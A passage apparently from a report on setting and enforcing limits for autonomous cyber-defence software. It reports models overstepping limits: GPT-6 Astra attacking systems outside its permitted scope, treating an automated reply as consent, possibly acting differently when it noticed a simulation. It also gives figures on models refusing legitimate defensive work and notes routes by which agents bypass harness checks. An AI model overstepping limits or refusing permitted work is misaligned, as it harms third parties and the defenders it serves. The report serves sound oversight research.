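Abdelrazek, Ertas and Silva (2026) try to formalise this kind of translation in *A Standardized Ontology for Intent-Based Security Management in Autonomous Networks*, which describes a security vocabulary they designed for TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association. In their example, attackers flood a mobile-network station that serves industrial drones. The operator wants the software to stop any attack within 50 milliseconds and add no more than 20 milliseconds of delay to the network. Inspecting every packet would stop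 the attack in 10 milliseconds but add 35 milliseconds of delay. Throttling requests would take 30 milliseconds and add 15. The software chooses throttling because packet inspection would break the delay limit.

The two demands can conflict, but this example is easy because throttling satisfies both. If throttling took 60 milliseconds, neither option would qualify. The method picks the fastest option that meets every limit, so it would pick nothing, and the operator would need to have specified beforehand which limit matters more. Abdelrazek and colleagues worked through the example on paper, using figures they supplied themselves, and did not run it on a network.

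### From an alert to a response

*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the alert instead of the goal. It uses D3FEND, an ontology from the American non-profit MITRE. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, which software can search. D3FEND covers attack techniques, defence techniques, and the "digital artifacts" both act on, such as files, processes and network traffic. For example, an attack technique might modify a configuration file, and a defence technique might delete or restore it.

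Suppose an intruder has set up a scheduled job on a server that regularly runs a malicious script. The script contacts the intruder's computer at an address that keeps changing. The proposed system would respond as follows.

1. Detection software matches each alert to a known attack technique.
2. The system uses details in the alert to identify the actual files and connections involved.
3. It searches D3FEND for defences that act on the same things in a suitable way. It rules out "restoring" a connection that the intruder created, for example, because there is no good earlier state to go back to.
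4. A planning program chooses among the candidates. Here it might block the connection and then remove the script.
5. An enforcement program translates each choice into settings for whatever security tools the network has. If the planner has marked a choice as persistent, the program keeps checking that it remains in force.

Huang and colleagues define an intent as a record with four parts: the attack technique, the technical details of the alert, the artifact and the chosen defence. This is much narrower than strategic intent. An intent such as "Remove this script" is close to an order, and the record doesn't include the director's reasons for wanting the script removed.

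Those reasons matter when several defences would work. In another of their examples, an intruder tampers with the part of a Unix-like system that checks passwords. Blocking certain system calls, ending a process, deleting a file or restarting the machine might each be enough. But restarting a hospital ward's server causes clinical problems that restarting an office laptop does not, and D3FEND does not record which wards depend on which machine. Huang and colleagues leave that judgement to the planner's reward function, a formula that combines availability, confidentiality, integrity and cost into one number. They do not supply the formula, and they assume that a best strategy for it exists.

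The researchers tested only the two responses to the scheduled job, on one infected application in a test cluster, and report that both worked. They didn't evaluate the performance of the whole method. The test supports the claim that software can turn a chosen response into settings, but it doesn't show whether software can choose the response its owners would want.

### The threshold for isolating one machine

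For a single isolation, one number can express the owners' preferences: the threshold introduced earlier. The software should isolate a machine when the probability *p* of a real attack is above *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a mistaken isolation and *L* is the loss that isolation would avoid.

Suppose isolating a compromised laptop or core server in time would avoid a loss of $2 million. If wrongly isolating the laptop costs $50,000, the software should isolate it when the probability of compromise is above 50,000 / 2,050,000, or about 2.4 per cent. If wrongly isolating the server costs $1 million, the threshold is 1,000,000 / 3,000,000, or about 33 per cent.

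A director may find these percentages easier to judge as ratios of mistakes to attacks. At the laptop's threshold, the software would isolate 40 harmless laptops for every one that an intruder controls, and the 40 mistakes would together cost as much as the attack. For the server, the break-even point is two mistakes for each attack.

The team has to define *L* carefully. Isolating the server interrupts the wards, at a cost of $1 million, whether or not the attack is real. If $2 million is the total damage from an attack, isolating the server during a real one saves only $1 million, and the threshold rises from 33 to 50 per cent. The laptop's threshold hardly changes, so a loose definition is harmless there, but it could lead the software to make the wrong decision about the server.

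The team also has to check that *p* is a probability. The 98 per cent confidence score in Geer's essay for AFCEA is a probability only if about 98 of every 100 alerts with that score are real attacks. If only 20 are, the software should leave the server connected but still isolate a laptop with the same score.

### A budget for many isolations

A threshold governs one decision at a time, so software can apply it correctly all month and still miss the hospital's target. The 99.9 per cent target allows only 43.2 minutes of interruption in 30 days. Suppose the software isolates 400 office machines in a month, and each isolation has a 1 per cent chance of causing a 15-minute outage of a core service, perhaps because somebody has been running a shared program on a desktop computer. The expected interruption is

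400 × 0.01 × 15 = 60 minutes.

Each isolation adds nine seconds to the expected total, too little to seem worth a phone call. But two outages use 30 minutes of the allowance, and a third exceeds it. If the risks are independent, the hospital has about a 24 per cent chance of meeting its target.

The hospital therefore needs a cumulative risk budget, a limit on the total expected harm from all the software's actions over a period. The software would deduct 0.15 minutes for each isolation of this kind, and would use up the 43.2 minutes after 288 isolations. That limit is too high if the director wants to be reasonably sure of meeting the target, because downtime would average 43.2 minutes and many months would be worse. For a 95 per cent chance of no more than two outages, the limit would have to be about 82 such isolations a month. The 43.2 minutes also have to cover failed disks and planned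 maintenance, so the security software should get only part of them.

The director must also decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the software stopped isolating machines on the 20th of the month, an intruder who arrived on the 21st would meet no automatic defence. A better rule might raise the cost assigned to further mistakes. For example, if the cost of wrongly isolating the core server rises from $1 million to $3 million, the threshold for isolating it rises from 33 to 60 per cent. The software would still respond to the clearest attacks and could refer less certain cases to the manager.

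A monthly budget for mistaken isolations does not prevent them from happening all at once. One faulty update to the detection software could cause a hundred in a minute, so the hospital also needs a limit per hour or per department, like the one that would have kept its pharmacy open.

### What agents learn from a reward

Researchers have studied what happens when people express the whole goal of network defence as numbers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated network and receives a numerical reward after each step. This reward is the only statement of intent the program gets, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can.

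In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) compared three rewards in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which an attacker spreads from machine to machine along a line. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026), they extended the comparison to five rewards and added MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 machines. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting, and tested each agent 1,000 times. They scored the agents by the number of machines the attacker controlled at any point in a step, whatever reward the agent had learned from.

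The table gives the average number of machines under the attacker's control, so lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a clean network | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Points for a clean network, penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Penalty for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Penalty for each compromised machine | 6.29 | Not tested |
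| Detailed penalties for machines and for the agent's own actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

The "worst outcome" in Yawning Titan is the loss of every machine, while in MiniCAGE it is disruption of the main operational server. A "clean" network in MiniCAGE also requires the attacker to stay in the part used by ordinary employees.

Simple rewards for a clean network usually produced better defenders than detailed lists of penalties. Penalizing only the worst outcome worked badly, partly because an agent meets that outcome less often as it improves and so has little left to learn from.

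The detailed penalties can set priorities that nobody consciously chose. The standard MiniCAGE reward deducts 1 point when the agent restores a machine and 0.1 points for each step that an employee's computer stays compromised, so one restoration is penalised as much as ten steps of compromise. Agents trained on this reward restored the company's servers about 57 times in 100 steps and employees' computers 16 times, even though the attacker had to pass through employees' computers to reach the servers. Agents rewarded for a clean network restored employees' computers 63 times and servers only 3 times. They made fewer restorations in total, although they were not penalised for restoring.

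Bates and colleagues consider the clean-network agents better aligned with a defender's goals. This is true if the goal is to keep attackers out of most of the network. The attacker gained high-level control of company servers 1.3 times per test against those agents, compared with 21.8 times against agents trained on the standard reward. But the attacker also disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per test against 0.03. The standard reward penalises that disruption by 10 points, and the agents trained on it seem to have learned to prevent it at the expense of nearly everything else. A hospital whose operational server ran intensive care might well prefer the standard-reward agents. In their worst 5 per cent of cases, the clean-network agents also had more machines compromised on average, 3.11 against 2.02.

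Simple rewards have other limits. In one version of Yawning Titan, the defender moved before the attacker and could only scan or restore machines. The attacker struck in nine steps out of ten, so the agent rarely saw a clean network and rarely earned a reward. Bates and colleagues found in 2025 that, on a network of 50 machines, the attacker controlled an average of 12.7 machines against these agents and 8.3 against agents penalised for each compromised machine. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in a simulation where several agents each defend part of a network. A shared reward for the health of the whole network gave each agent too little information about its own actions, so each agent's reward was based on its own part instead.

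People still have to decide what the reward values should be when a language model writes them. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes asking a model for rewards that would encourage the use of decoys. The researchers then refined the request so that placing a decoy would still carry a penalty, though a much smaller one than in the experts' version.

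*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. It recommends that developers write down the operational requirements, constraints and success criteria before they design a reward. It also recommends examining what a trained agent does and where, because a high score shows only that the agent has learned to score highly. This advice fits the experiments well, though some of the same researchers worked on both.

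### Priorities nobody wrote down

The people in charge may also leave something out. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested this in a simulated network of 16 machines. They excluded three important servers from the agent's reward: the login, database and public web servers. The trained agent scored well on that reward but never chose the action that best protected those servers. The servers suffered about as much damage as they did under a program that only watched.

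The researchers then tried to add the missing priority by giving agents a bonus during training for protecting the servers. With 16 machines, agents trained to protect availability chose the best protective action in 89 per cent of steps. With 46 machines, they did so in only 6 per cent. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare in the larger network for the agent to learn from it. Bonuses for confidentiality and integrity also became less effective, but by a smaller amount. A hospital that tested its order on a small copy of its network might have missed this problem.

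Their alternative leaves the trained agent alone and changes how it chooses actions in use. It mixes the agent's original preferences with a second set that favours the neglected servers:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × original preference + α × preference for the neglected servers.

The operator can change α, a number between 0 and 1, without retraining the agent, so its behaviour can change as soon as the priorities do. But protecting the chosen servers lowered the agent's score on its original task. With α at 1 and confidentiality as the priority, the agent protected those servers consistently but scored −3,648, worse than the −3,199 of the program that only watched. At 0.5 it scored −991, against −588 for the original agent. A version that switched priorities only after an attacker had hit one of the servers scored −970, but left them without special protection until then. The director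 still has to decide how much performance on the original task to give up for a priority.

Instructions in ordinary language can have the same gap. In *Synthetic APTs*, the prompt requires the AI defender to contain threats "while maintaining full availability of all server components". Taken literally, this forbids isolating a server even when an intruder controls it. The prompt's mission statement does not specify whether containment or availability takes priority, though a language model will probably find a sensible compromise.

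The compromise may also differ from one occasion to the next. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that using a language model to select responses introduces random variation into the defence. If an agent isolates the file server in one run out of 20, a team that replays the same alert ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it.

### Executives who will not give a number

Many executives would be reluctant to sign a document that prices an interruption to patient care at $1 million. In IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, suggests an easier approach. Leaders would name the processes that nobody may interrupt and those where software may act at once. They would also accept that "maybe one or two percent" of the software's immediate actions will be mistakes that someone reverses by hand.

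This is a good start, but the team should not turn it into a 98 per cent threshold. The executives have accepted an average over all actions, most of which may respond to very clear evidence, while a threshold applies to the least certain action the software may take. By the formula, a 98 per cent threshold would mean that a mistaken isolation does 49 times as much harm as a missed attack, which is implausible for a laptop.

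Rough figures are often enough. Suppose the executives can say only that the avoidable loss is between $500,000 and $8 million. The laptop's threshold is then between 0.6 and 9 per cent, so an alert with a 50 per cent chance of being real justifies isolating it whichever figure is right. The core server's threshold is between 11 and 67 per cent, so whether the same alert justifies isolating the server depends on the actual loss. For the server, the executives need to either narrow their estimate or require a person to decide.

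Some people will refuse on principle to put a value on harm to patients. The team can respect that by not authorizing the software to take actions that could cause such harm, although the hospital then accepts the risk of waiting for a person to decide.

### Asking, rehearsing and revising

Software can ask a person when it is unsure, and the threshold formula can help define "unsure". As in the earlier example, *d* is the damage an intruder would do during a phone call that settles whether the attack is real. Calling first is better than isolating at once when *p* is below *C* / (*C* + *d*). If *d* is $100,000, the software should call first when the probability is below 33 per cent for the laptop or 91 per cent for the core server. It would also need a minimum probability for calling, or it would call the manager about every trivial alert.

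This rule covers doubt about the facts but not doubt about what the hospital wants. Software could calculate a 99 per cent chance that an intruder controls a server and still have no information about whether the blood bank depends on that server. The hospital should also require the software to ask whenever two priorities conflict or a machine is missing from the list. This slows the defence on new machines, but the software only has to check a list rather than recognise an unforeseen case as unusual.

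Rehearsal can bring out priorities that nobody mentioned. The team could run last year's alerts through the draft order and show the director each action the software would have taken. She may not know her threshold for isolating the file server, but she can probably say whether it should have gone offline on a particular night in March. If she would have approved isolation at a probability of 60 per cent but not at 30, and the avoidable loss was $2 million, her answers imply that isolating the server needlessly would cost between about $860,000 and $3 million. Contradictory answers would also be useful, because the team could ask her about them before an attack.

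Replaying past incidents is an incomplete test because it cannot show how an intruder would have reacted to a different response, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. A replay with fixed timing may also overstate how well the software performs. In the Yawning Titan experiments, every kind of agent did worse when the order of moves varied than when the attacker always moved first. For agents trained on detailed penalties, the average number of compromised machines rose from 5.7 to 13.2.

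Revision deals with changes since the rehearsal. Huang and colleagues make each persistent response lapse after a set time unless the planner renews it. The hospital could do the same with the permissions in the director's order. If permission to isolate the listed servers expired every 30 days, someone would have had to check the list again before July, and might have noticed that the blood bank's records had moved onto one of them. If nobody renewed the permission, the software would have to ask before isolating any of those servers. Prohibitions should not expire, because a forgotten renewal would then allow the software to disconnect intensive-care equipment.

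## Whether limits can be enforced before each action

Even a clear instruction, such as "never disconnect intensive-care equipment", protects patients only if something stops the software before it violates it. People can't react fast enough to do this, but engineers can withhold the permission the software would need, check each action with a runtime monitor, cap the number of actions, or hand control to a simpler program when the software gets close to a boundary.

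### Withheld permissions

Under least privilege, intensive-care equipment rejects any command from the security software's account. But if the software is allowed to reconfigure the network switch that carries the equipment's readings, it can still cut the equipment off from the network. The hospital has to find and close every such indirect route.

Enforcing limits before each action is harder with AI agents because they can act in so many ways. An agent usually runs inside a harness, a program that passes the AI model's requests to software tools. *guardscope* (2026) points out that a checkpoint in front of the harness can read those requests in full, but misses tools the harness starts on its own machine and network connections the agent's code opens directly. A control deeper in the operating system could catch those actions, though it may have less information about their purpose.

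### A monitor with a memory

Some prohibitions depend on what has already happened. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks AI-written plans for responding to incidents, gives the example of restoring a machine before anyone has examined it for evidence. Restoring it a day later may be right, so the hospital can't simply withhold permission to restore machines.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor that can enforce such rules. The program must submit each step to the monitor before taking it, and the monitor tracks the current state. If the rules allow the step in that state, the program proceeds and the monitor updates the state. Otherwise the monitor halts the program. For the hospital's rule, the monitor needs two states for each machine, "not yet copied" and "copied", and it blocks restoration while the machine is "not yet copied".

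The monitor works only if every relevant step reaches it, the program cannot tamper with it, and it can stop the program. Its rules must also cover every way to perform a forbidden action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. "Disconnect" could similarly mean closing a network port, changing a firewall rule, disabling a login or shutting a machine down.

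Protecting the monitor from the agent is becoming harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated network in every run they completed. The UK's AI Security Institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is a good reason to run the monitor on a separate machine where the agent has no permissions, although the test did not involve a runtime monitor.

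The monitor should also fail in different cases from the agent. Ghanem shows that a checker that fails in the same cases as the agent catches fewer mistakes than its overall error rate suggests. Suppose one case in ten is hard. In hard cases the agent chooses wrongly half the time and the checker misses half of those wrong choices, while neither fails in easy cases. Each then has an average failure rate of 5 per cent. A wrong action gets through in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent of all cases, ten times the 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent that would get through if their failures were unrelated.

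Ghanem therefore recommends fixed rules or formal proofs for the faults they can cover. *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for defending vehicles, mostly follows this advice. Before each defensive step, fixed rules check that the objective is on an approved list, that the action suits the objective, that the information behind the action came from authenticated sources, and that any data will go only to trusted destinations. The design also uses a language model to check whether the action suits the objective, but that model could miss the same errors as the agent.

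Another approach is to limit which actions the agent can request. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a language model may choose to block an internet address and supply the address. A separate program checks that the address is valid and writes the command, so the model can't write commands, though it can still choose the wrong address.

### Caps on actions and machines

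A monitor that checks each action separately would have let the hospital's software isolate every laptop in the pharmacy, but a monitor that keeps a running total can prevent this. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a payment assistant with a daily limit for each recipient. Before each transfer, the monitor adds the new amount to the day's total for that recipient and refuses the transfer if the result exceeds the limit. A monitor could enforce the hospital's limit of five isolations per department per hour, and its monthly risk budget, in the same way.

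The *Constrained-Action* system already has such limits. It caps the number of actions per processing cycle and imposes a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again.

A cap guarantees only that a count stays within a limit, so the hospital must count the right thing. One change to a network switch counts as a single action but could disconnect forty machines. To cap machines instead of actions, the monitor needs an accurate map of what depends on what. Agents also need to share a counter, because ten agents with a limit of five machines each could isolate fifty.

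A cap applies whether the software is making a mistake or responding to a real emergency. If a worm has infected thirty laptops, a cap of five stops the software from isolating the other twenty-five. As with the monthly budget, the director has to decide what happens when the software reaches the cap.

### A simpler controller to fall back on

Sometimes blocking an action isn't enough. If a monitor rejects an autopilot's command, something else still has to fly the aircraft. The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted backup, and a monitor switches control between them.

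*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. A checker lets the fast program only rearrange the items, not change them, and then confirms that the list is in order. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

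Because a controller's command often can't be checked for correctness in this way, the monitor determines whether the backup could still recover if the command took effect. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range where a simpler controller, based on that of the older 747, could keep it stable.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the arrangement for AI controllers. For a balancing pendulum, they estimated the range of positions and speeds from which the backup could bring it upright, and switched to the backup before the pendulum left that range. A small rover was too complicated for this method, so they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The backup prevented faults in both systems. They warn that repeated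 switching between controllers can make a system unstable.

The guarantee holds only if the untrusted controller cannot corrupt the backup and the backup works correctly and in time. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that engineers must look for shared parts, such as sensors and power supplies, whose failure could disable both controllers.

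Nobody has equations that predict an intruder's next move, so a computer network is more like the rover than the pendulum. The hospital can still define a rough recoverable region for harm its own software causes. Suppose it can tolerate losing 20 office machines for an hour, and its technicians can reconnect that many in that time. Once 15 machines are isolated, the monitor could switch control from the AI agent to a backup, Hutchins's short list of fixed responses. The backup could isolate five more machines before it had to call the manager. This keeps the number of isolated machines within what the technicians can reconnect in an hour, but it doesn't limit the damage the intruder does.

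### What a halting monitor cannot promise

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something never happens. Any execution that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. "Never delete logs" is a safety property because the software breaks the rule the moment it deletes a log.

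His contrasting example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop acting. The service might still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the monitor never has a violation to block. Similarly, the hospital's monitor could forbid the software to isolate anything else until it has reconnected a ward's server, but this would not ensure that the software reconnects it.

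Making a monitor stricter never causes it to violate a safety property, and a monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety property. Prohibitions of this kind therefore cannot conflict with each other. The director doesn't need to rank her two prohibitions, but she does need to rank patient care and confidentiality, because they are outcomes and outcomes can conflict.

An order worded with "never" can still require the software to act. "Never leave a compromised server connected" sounds like a prohibition, but the software has to disconnect the server to obey it. The director can tell a prohibition from a requirement to act by asking whether software that did nothing would obey the order.

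Confidentiality is even harder to enforce. What an outsider can infer from a system's behaviour depends on how the system would have behaved with different data, but a monitor observes only the current run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a patient's file, but this also blocks legitimate messages.

Ray extends the analysis to AI agents and adds that the monitor must be able to check the condition. "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" requires judging what is personal. A judge already making the best use of its information can miss fewer violations only by blocking more legitimate messages. The hospital has the same problem if it forbids the software to isolate "any machine a patient's care depends on". A monitor can enforce a list of such machines exactly, but the list may omit the blood bank's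 old server.

Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce some promises. In Ray's example, every payment must eventually have a confirmation, and a monitor can enforce this rule by holding back the payment until the confirmation arrives. Similarly, the hospital could refuse to isolate a server until the network switch has accepted an instruction to reconnect it in ten minutes. The hospital would then depend on the switch to carry out that instruction.

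### Events a monitor can observe but not prevent

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider noted that the rule "nobody waits more than a set number of seconds" has a clear moment of violation, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop the clock. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues made this precise by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens through an action it can prevent.

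They compare two rules about time.

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and blocking any login that comes too soon.
- Every request must receive a delivery within three units of time. A monitor can't enforce this. If no delivery has arrived when time runs out, the next event is a clock tick, which it cannot block.

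Many goals in cyber defence resemble the delivery rule. The mobile-network operator who wanted every attack stopped within 50 milliseconds set a deadline, and so does a hospital that promises 99.9 per cent availability. The hospital can keep its security software within a limit on isolations, but a failed disk can still use up the month's allowed downtime.

As with the login rule, an event the monitor can't prevent can still trigger a prohibition on an action it can block. For example, a monitor may be unable to stop a technician from moving the blood bank's records onto another server, but it can observe the change and then block the software from isolating that server until the director has reviewed it.

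The monitor can therefore enforce the director's prohibitions and caps, provided it can check them and covers every route. The software can pursue the outcomes she wants but can't guarantee them, so the hospital has to measure how well it does. A breached prohibition means the enforcement has a fault. A missed outcome might also be due to such a fault, or to an unusually strong attack or prohibitions that were too strict.

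### SecODD's action envelope

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a way to organise such limits in a security department. They adapt the operational design domain used for self-driving cars, which defines the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version for cyber defence is

ODD_sec ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*.

Here *A* is the set of asset types, such as computers and accounts, *T* is the set of time periods, *D* is the set of data sensitivity levels and *P* is the set of possible responses. The product contains every combination of the four, and the action envelope is the subset that the organisation authorises. Five asset types, three periods, three sensitivity levels and six responses give 270 combinations to allow or forbid. The hospital could let software isolate an office laptop on an ordinary night but not during a system migration. Separate lists of machines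 and actions could not express that rule.

Kang and colleagues give an example for a company.

| Part of the envelope | Authorised | Outside normal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production computers, isolated test accounts | Production accounts, services customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes |
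| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several organisations |

The limits can change with circumstances. The software may temporarily be allowed to isolate a production machine if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found that the systems reporting them are trustworthy. If a hospital copied the company's table, its software could do little on the wards without explicit advance permission, because patient records are sensitive personal data.

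The software is always in one of four control states.

- **Advisory:** it proposes actions and a person approves them.
- **Reversible automated:** it acts alone, but staff must be able to undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated:** it acts alone on critical systems with advance permission, and people must review the action afterwards.
- **Halt:** it stops, and its authority shrinks to a minimum.

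Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can change the system's state. If it lacks current information about planned network changes, it switches from automatic containment to giving advice.

Kang and colleagues also turn human oversight into a measurable probability:

*P*_int(*s*, *t*) = probability that a qualified person overrides within *τ*_O, given control state *s* and time *t*.

An organisation estimates the probability that staff will override the software within a time limit, *τ*_O, from records of how quickly they acknowledge alerts, whether the override works and who is on call. If staff succeed in 19 of 20 drills by day and 12 of 20 at night, the estimates are 0.95 and 0.6, and a single average would hide the weaker night shift. But the organisation chooses the time limit, so if it allows an hour, it can report a high probability even when the software does irreversible harm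 in two seconds.

To show that it took proper care, an organisation must meet seven evidence conditions. It must have:

1. a dated version of the envelope and a list of forbidden actions
2. advance authorisation and timely human review for high-impact actions
3. independent tests, including trials in which the software runs without power to act
4. logs that reveal tampering
5. safety updates installed by the vendor's deadline
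6. regular rehearsals of overriding the software and undoing its actions
7. incident reports to an authority after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call this a "safe harbor", though it gives no legal immunity. After an incident, investigators would consider whether the action fell outside the envelope, how likely a timely override was and whether any evidence condition had failed. A weighted sum of the three indicates how accountable the organisation using the software is. Most of this scheme provides proof for use after an incident, so a runtime monitor would still have to block unauthorised actions.

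In a mass-lockout scenario described by Kang and colleagues, an agent has permission to revoke every account in an organisation. Maintenance causes the system's clocks to drift, and because one-time login codes depend on accurate clocks, many legitimate logins fail. The agent misclassifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out. The conditions are outside the declared envelope, but the agent alerts a person only after acting. Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's default powers and require two people to approve it. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would have to halt or be restricted to giving advice, and the organisation would use narrower measures such as limiting the rate of login attempts.

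Removing that one permission would not be enough, because an agent that may lock single accounts could lock a thousand one after another. The envelope is a set of individual actions in context, so it does not by itself cap a sequence of them. Kang and colleagues list the lack of a cap among the scenario's failures. An organisation could add the running total of locked accounts to the context the envelope considers.

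The evaluation applied the framework to two invented failures, not to a working security department, so the passes and fails only illustrate how an audit might go. The other scenario, in which software mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware, shows why the description of the software's limits matters. Override, evidence and rollback all pass the audit, but the software still disrupts a service because nobody had included the migration in those limits.

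### Attacks blocked, tasks lost and delay added

Researchers have tested runtime rules mainly on AI agents that do office work and customer service. A common test is AgentDojo, which *AgentCap* (2026) describes as 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases in banking, travel, messaging and office software. In the attack cases, an outsider tries to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's.

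Progent, a system that checks every tool call against fixed rules, did well on this test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites Progent's revised results with GPT-4o, an older model. With the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with the rules (61.3 per cent) than without them (54.0 per cent).

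An agent can obey its rules and still fail at many of its tasks. In *Soteria* (2026), a monitored agent handling airline customer service broke none of its specified rules in five runs, but completed only 50.8 per cent of tasks within those rules. The monitor was probably not the main cause, because the agent completed even fewer tasks within the rules when it had no guardrail.

Blocking an action sometimes helps an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks that raised both safety and task success, because the blocked actions would have corrupted the data the agent needed. In *SecureClaw* (2026), allowing the agent to recover after a blocked action raised task completion by 16.0 percentage points on one test and 26.7 on another, without letting more attacks succeed.

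Other monitors interrupt much more legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless ones. That rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped a hospital's response to an intruder. Unlike a cap of five isolations, some defences work only if they first recognise the attack. *AIRGuard* (2026) found that its own guard failed mainly when it did not recognise one.

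Checking each action before it runs usually adds little delay. *SecureClaw* took about 15 milliseconds for a simple rule lookup and 149 milliseconds for a version that distributes the check, compared with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a language model to produce a response. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) reports timings that imply a security agent took about 6.3 seconds to respond in full, including the 60 per cent of that time it spent writing an explanation. The slower check would add just over 2 per cent to the total. In the hospital's time budget, the fixed rule had 15 seconds to spare against the fastest intruder, so the delay is a weak reason to leave out the check.

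These tests show that software can check actions quickly and block many bad ones, but not how often the same checks would stop a hospital from containing a real intruder.

### Instructions given to the model alone

The simpler alternative is to tell the model its limits and rely on it to follow them. The AI Security Institute tested this in a simulated security exercise, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

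The institute had switched off the classifiers, separate filters meant to block such activity. It then narrowed the instructions to allow attacks only on a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

The 29.2 per cent does not predict Astra's behaviour in ordinary use, because the standard safeguards were off. The institute also said the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The ranking mixes obedience with ability, since GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it respected the limits or could not complete the attack. The models were also taking part in a security exercise, not defending a network. But the test shows that a model can break a clear instruction, and that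 making the instruction clearer may not be enough.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of this kind of behaviour. The institute's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured whether the model could break into a network, but not whether it would stay within a permitted scope.

The hospital should still tell its agent what is forbidden, because an agent that follows the instruction will be blocked by the monitor less often. But the hospital should not count the instruction as enforcement. It should also treat an unanswered request for permission as a refusal, and never send an automatic reply that the agent could read as consent.

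### Limits the hospital did not write

An AI model also comes with limits chosen by its provider. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems, commercial models refused much of the work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how often such refusals happen, using 2,390 requests to three models. The requests came from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

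The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. The refusal rate was 43.8 per cent for hardening systems, 34.3 per cent for analysing malware and 18.9 per cent for responding to incidents, but zero for analysing logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing terms common in attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other requests. Defenders have to use such terms to describe what an intruder has done.

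The models refused requests more often when users said the work was authorised (21.8 per cent) than when they didn't (11.6 per cent). People may mention authorisation more often when they ask for something sensitive, so this comparison doesn't prove that the statement caused the refusals. Providers also have good reason to distrust a claim of authorisation, because an attacker can make it too. One refused request in the study was for a program to try default passwords across a network, which either an attacker or a defender could use.

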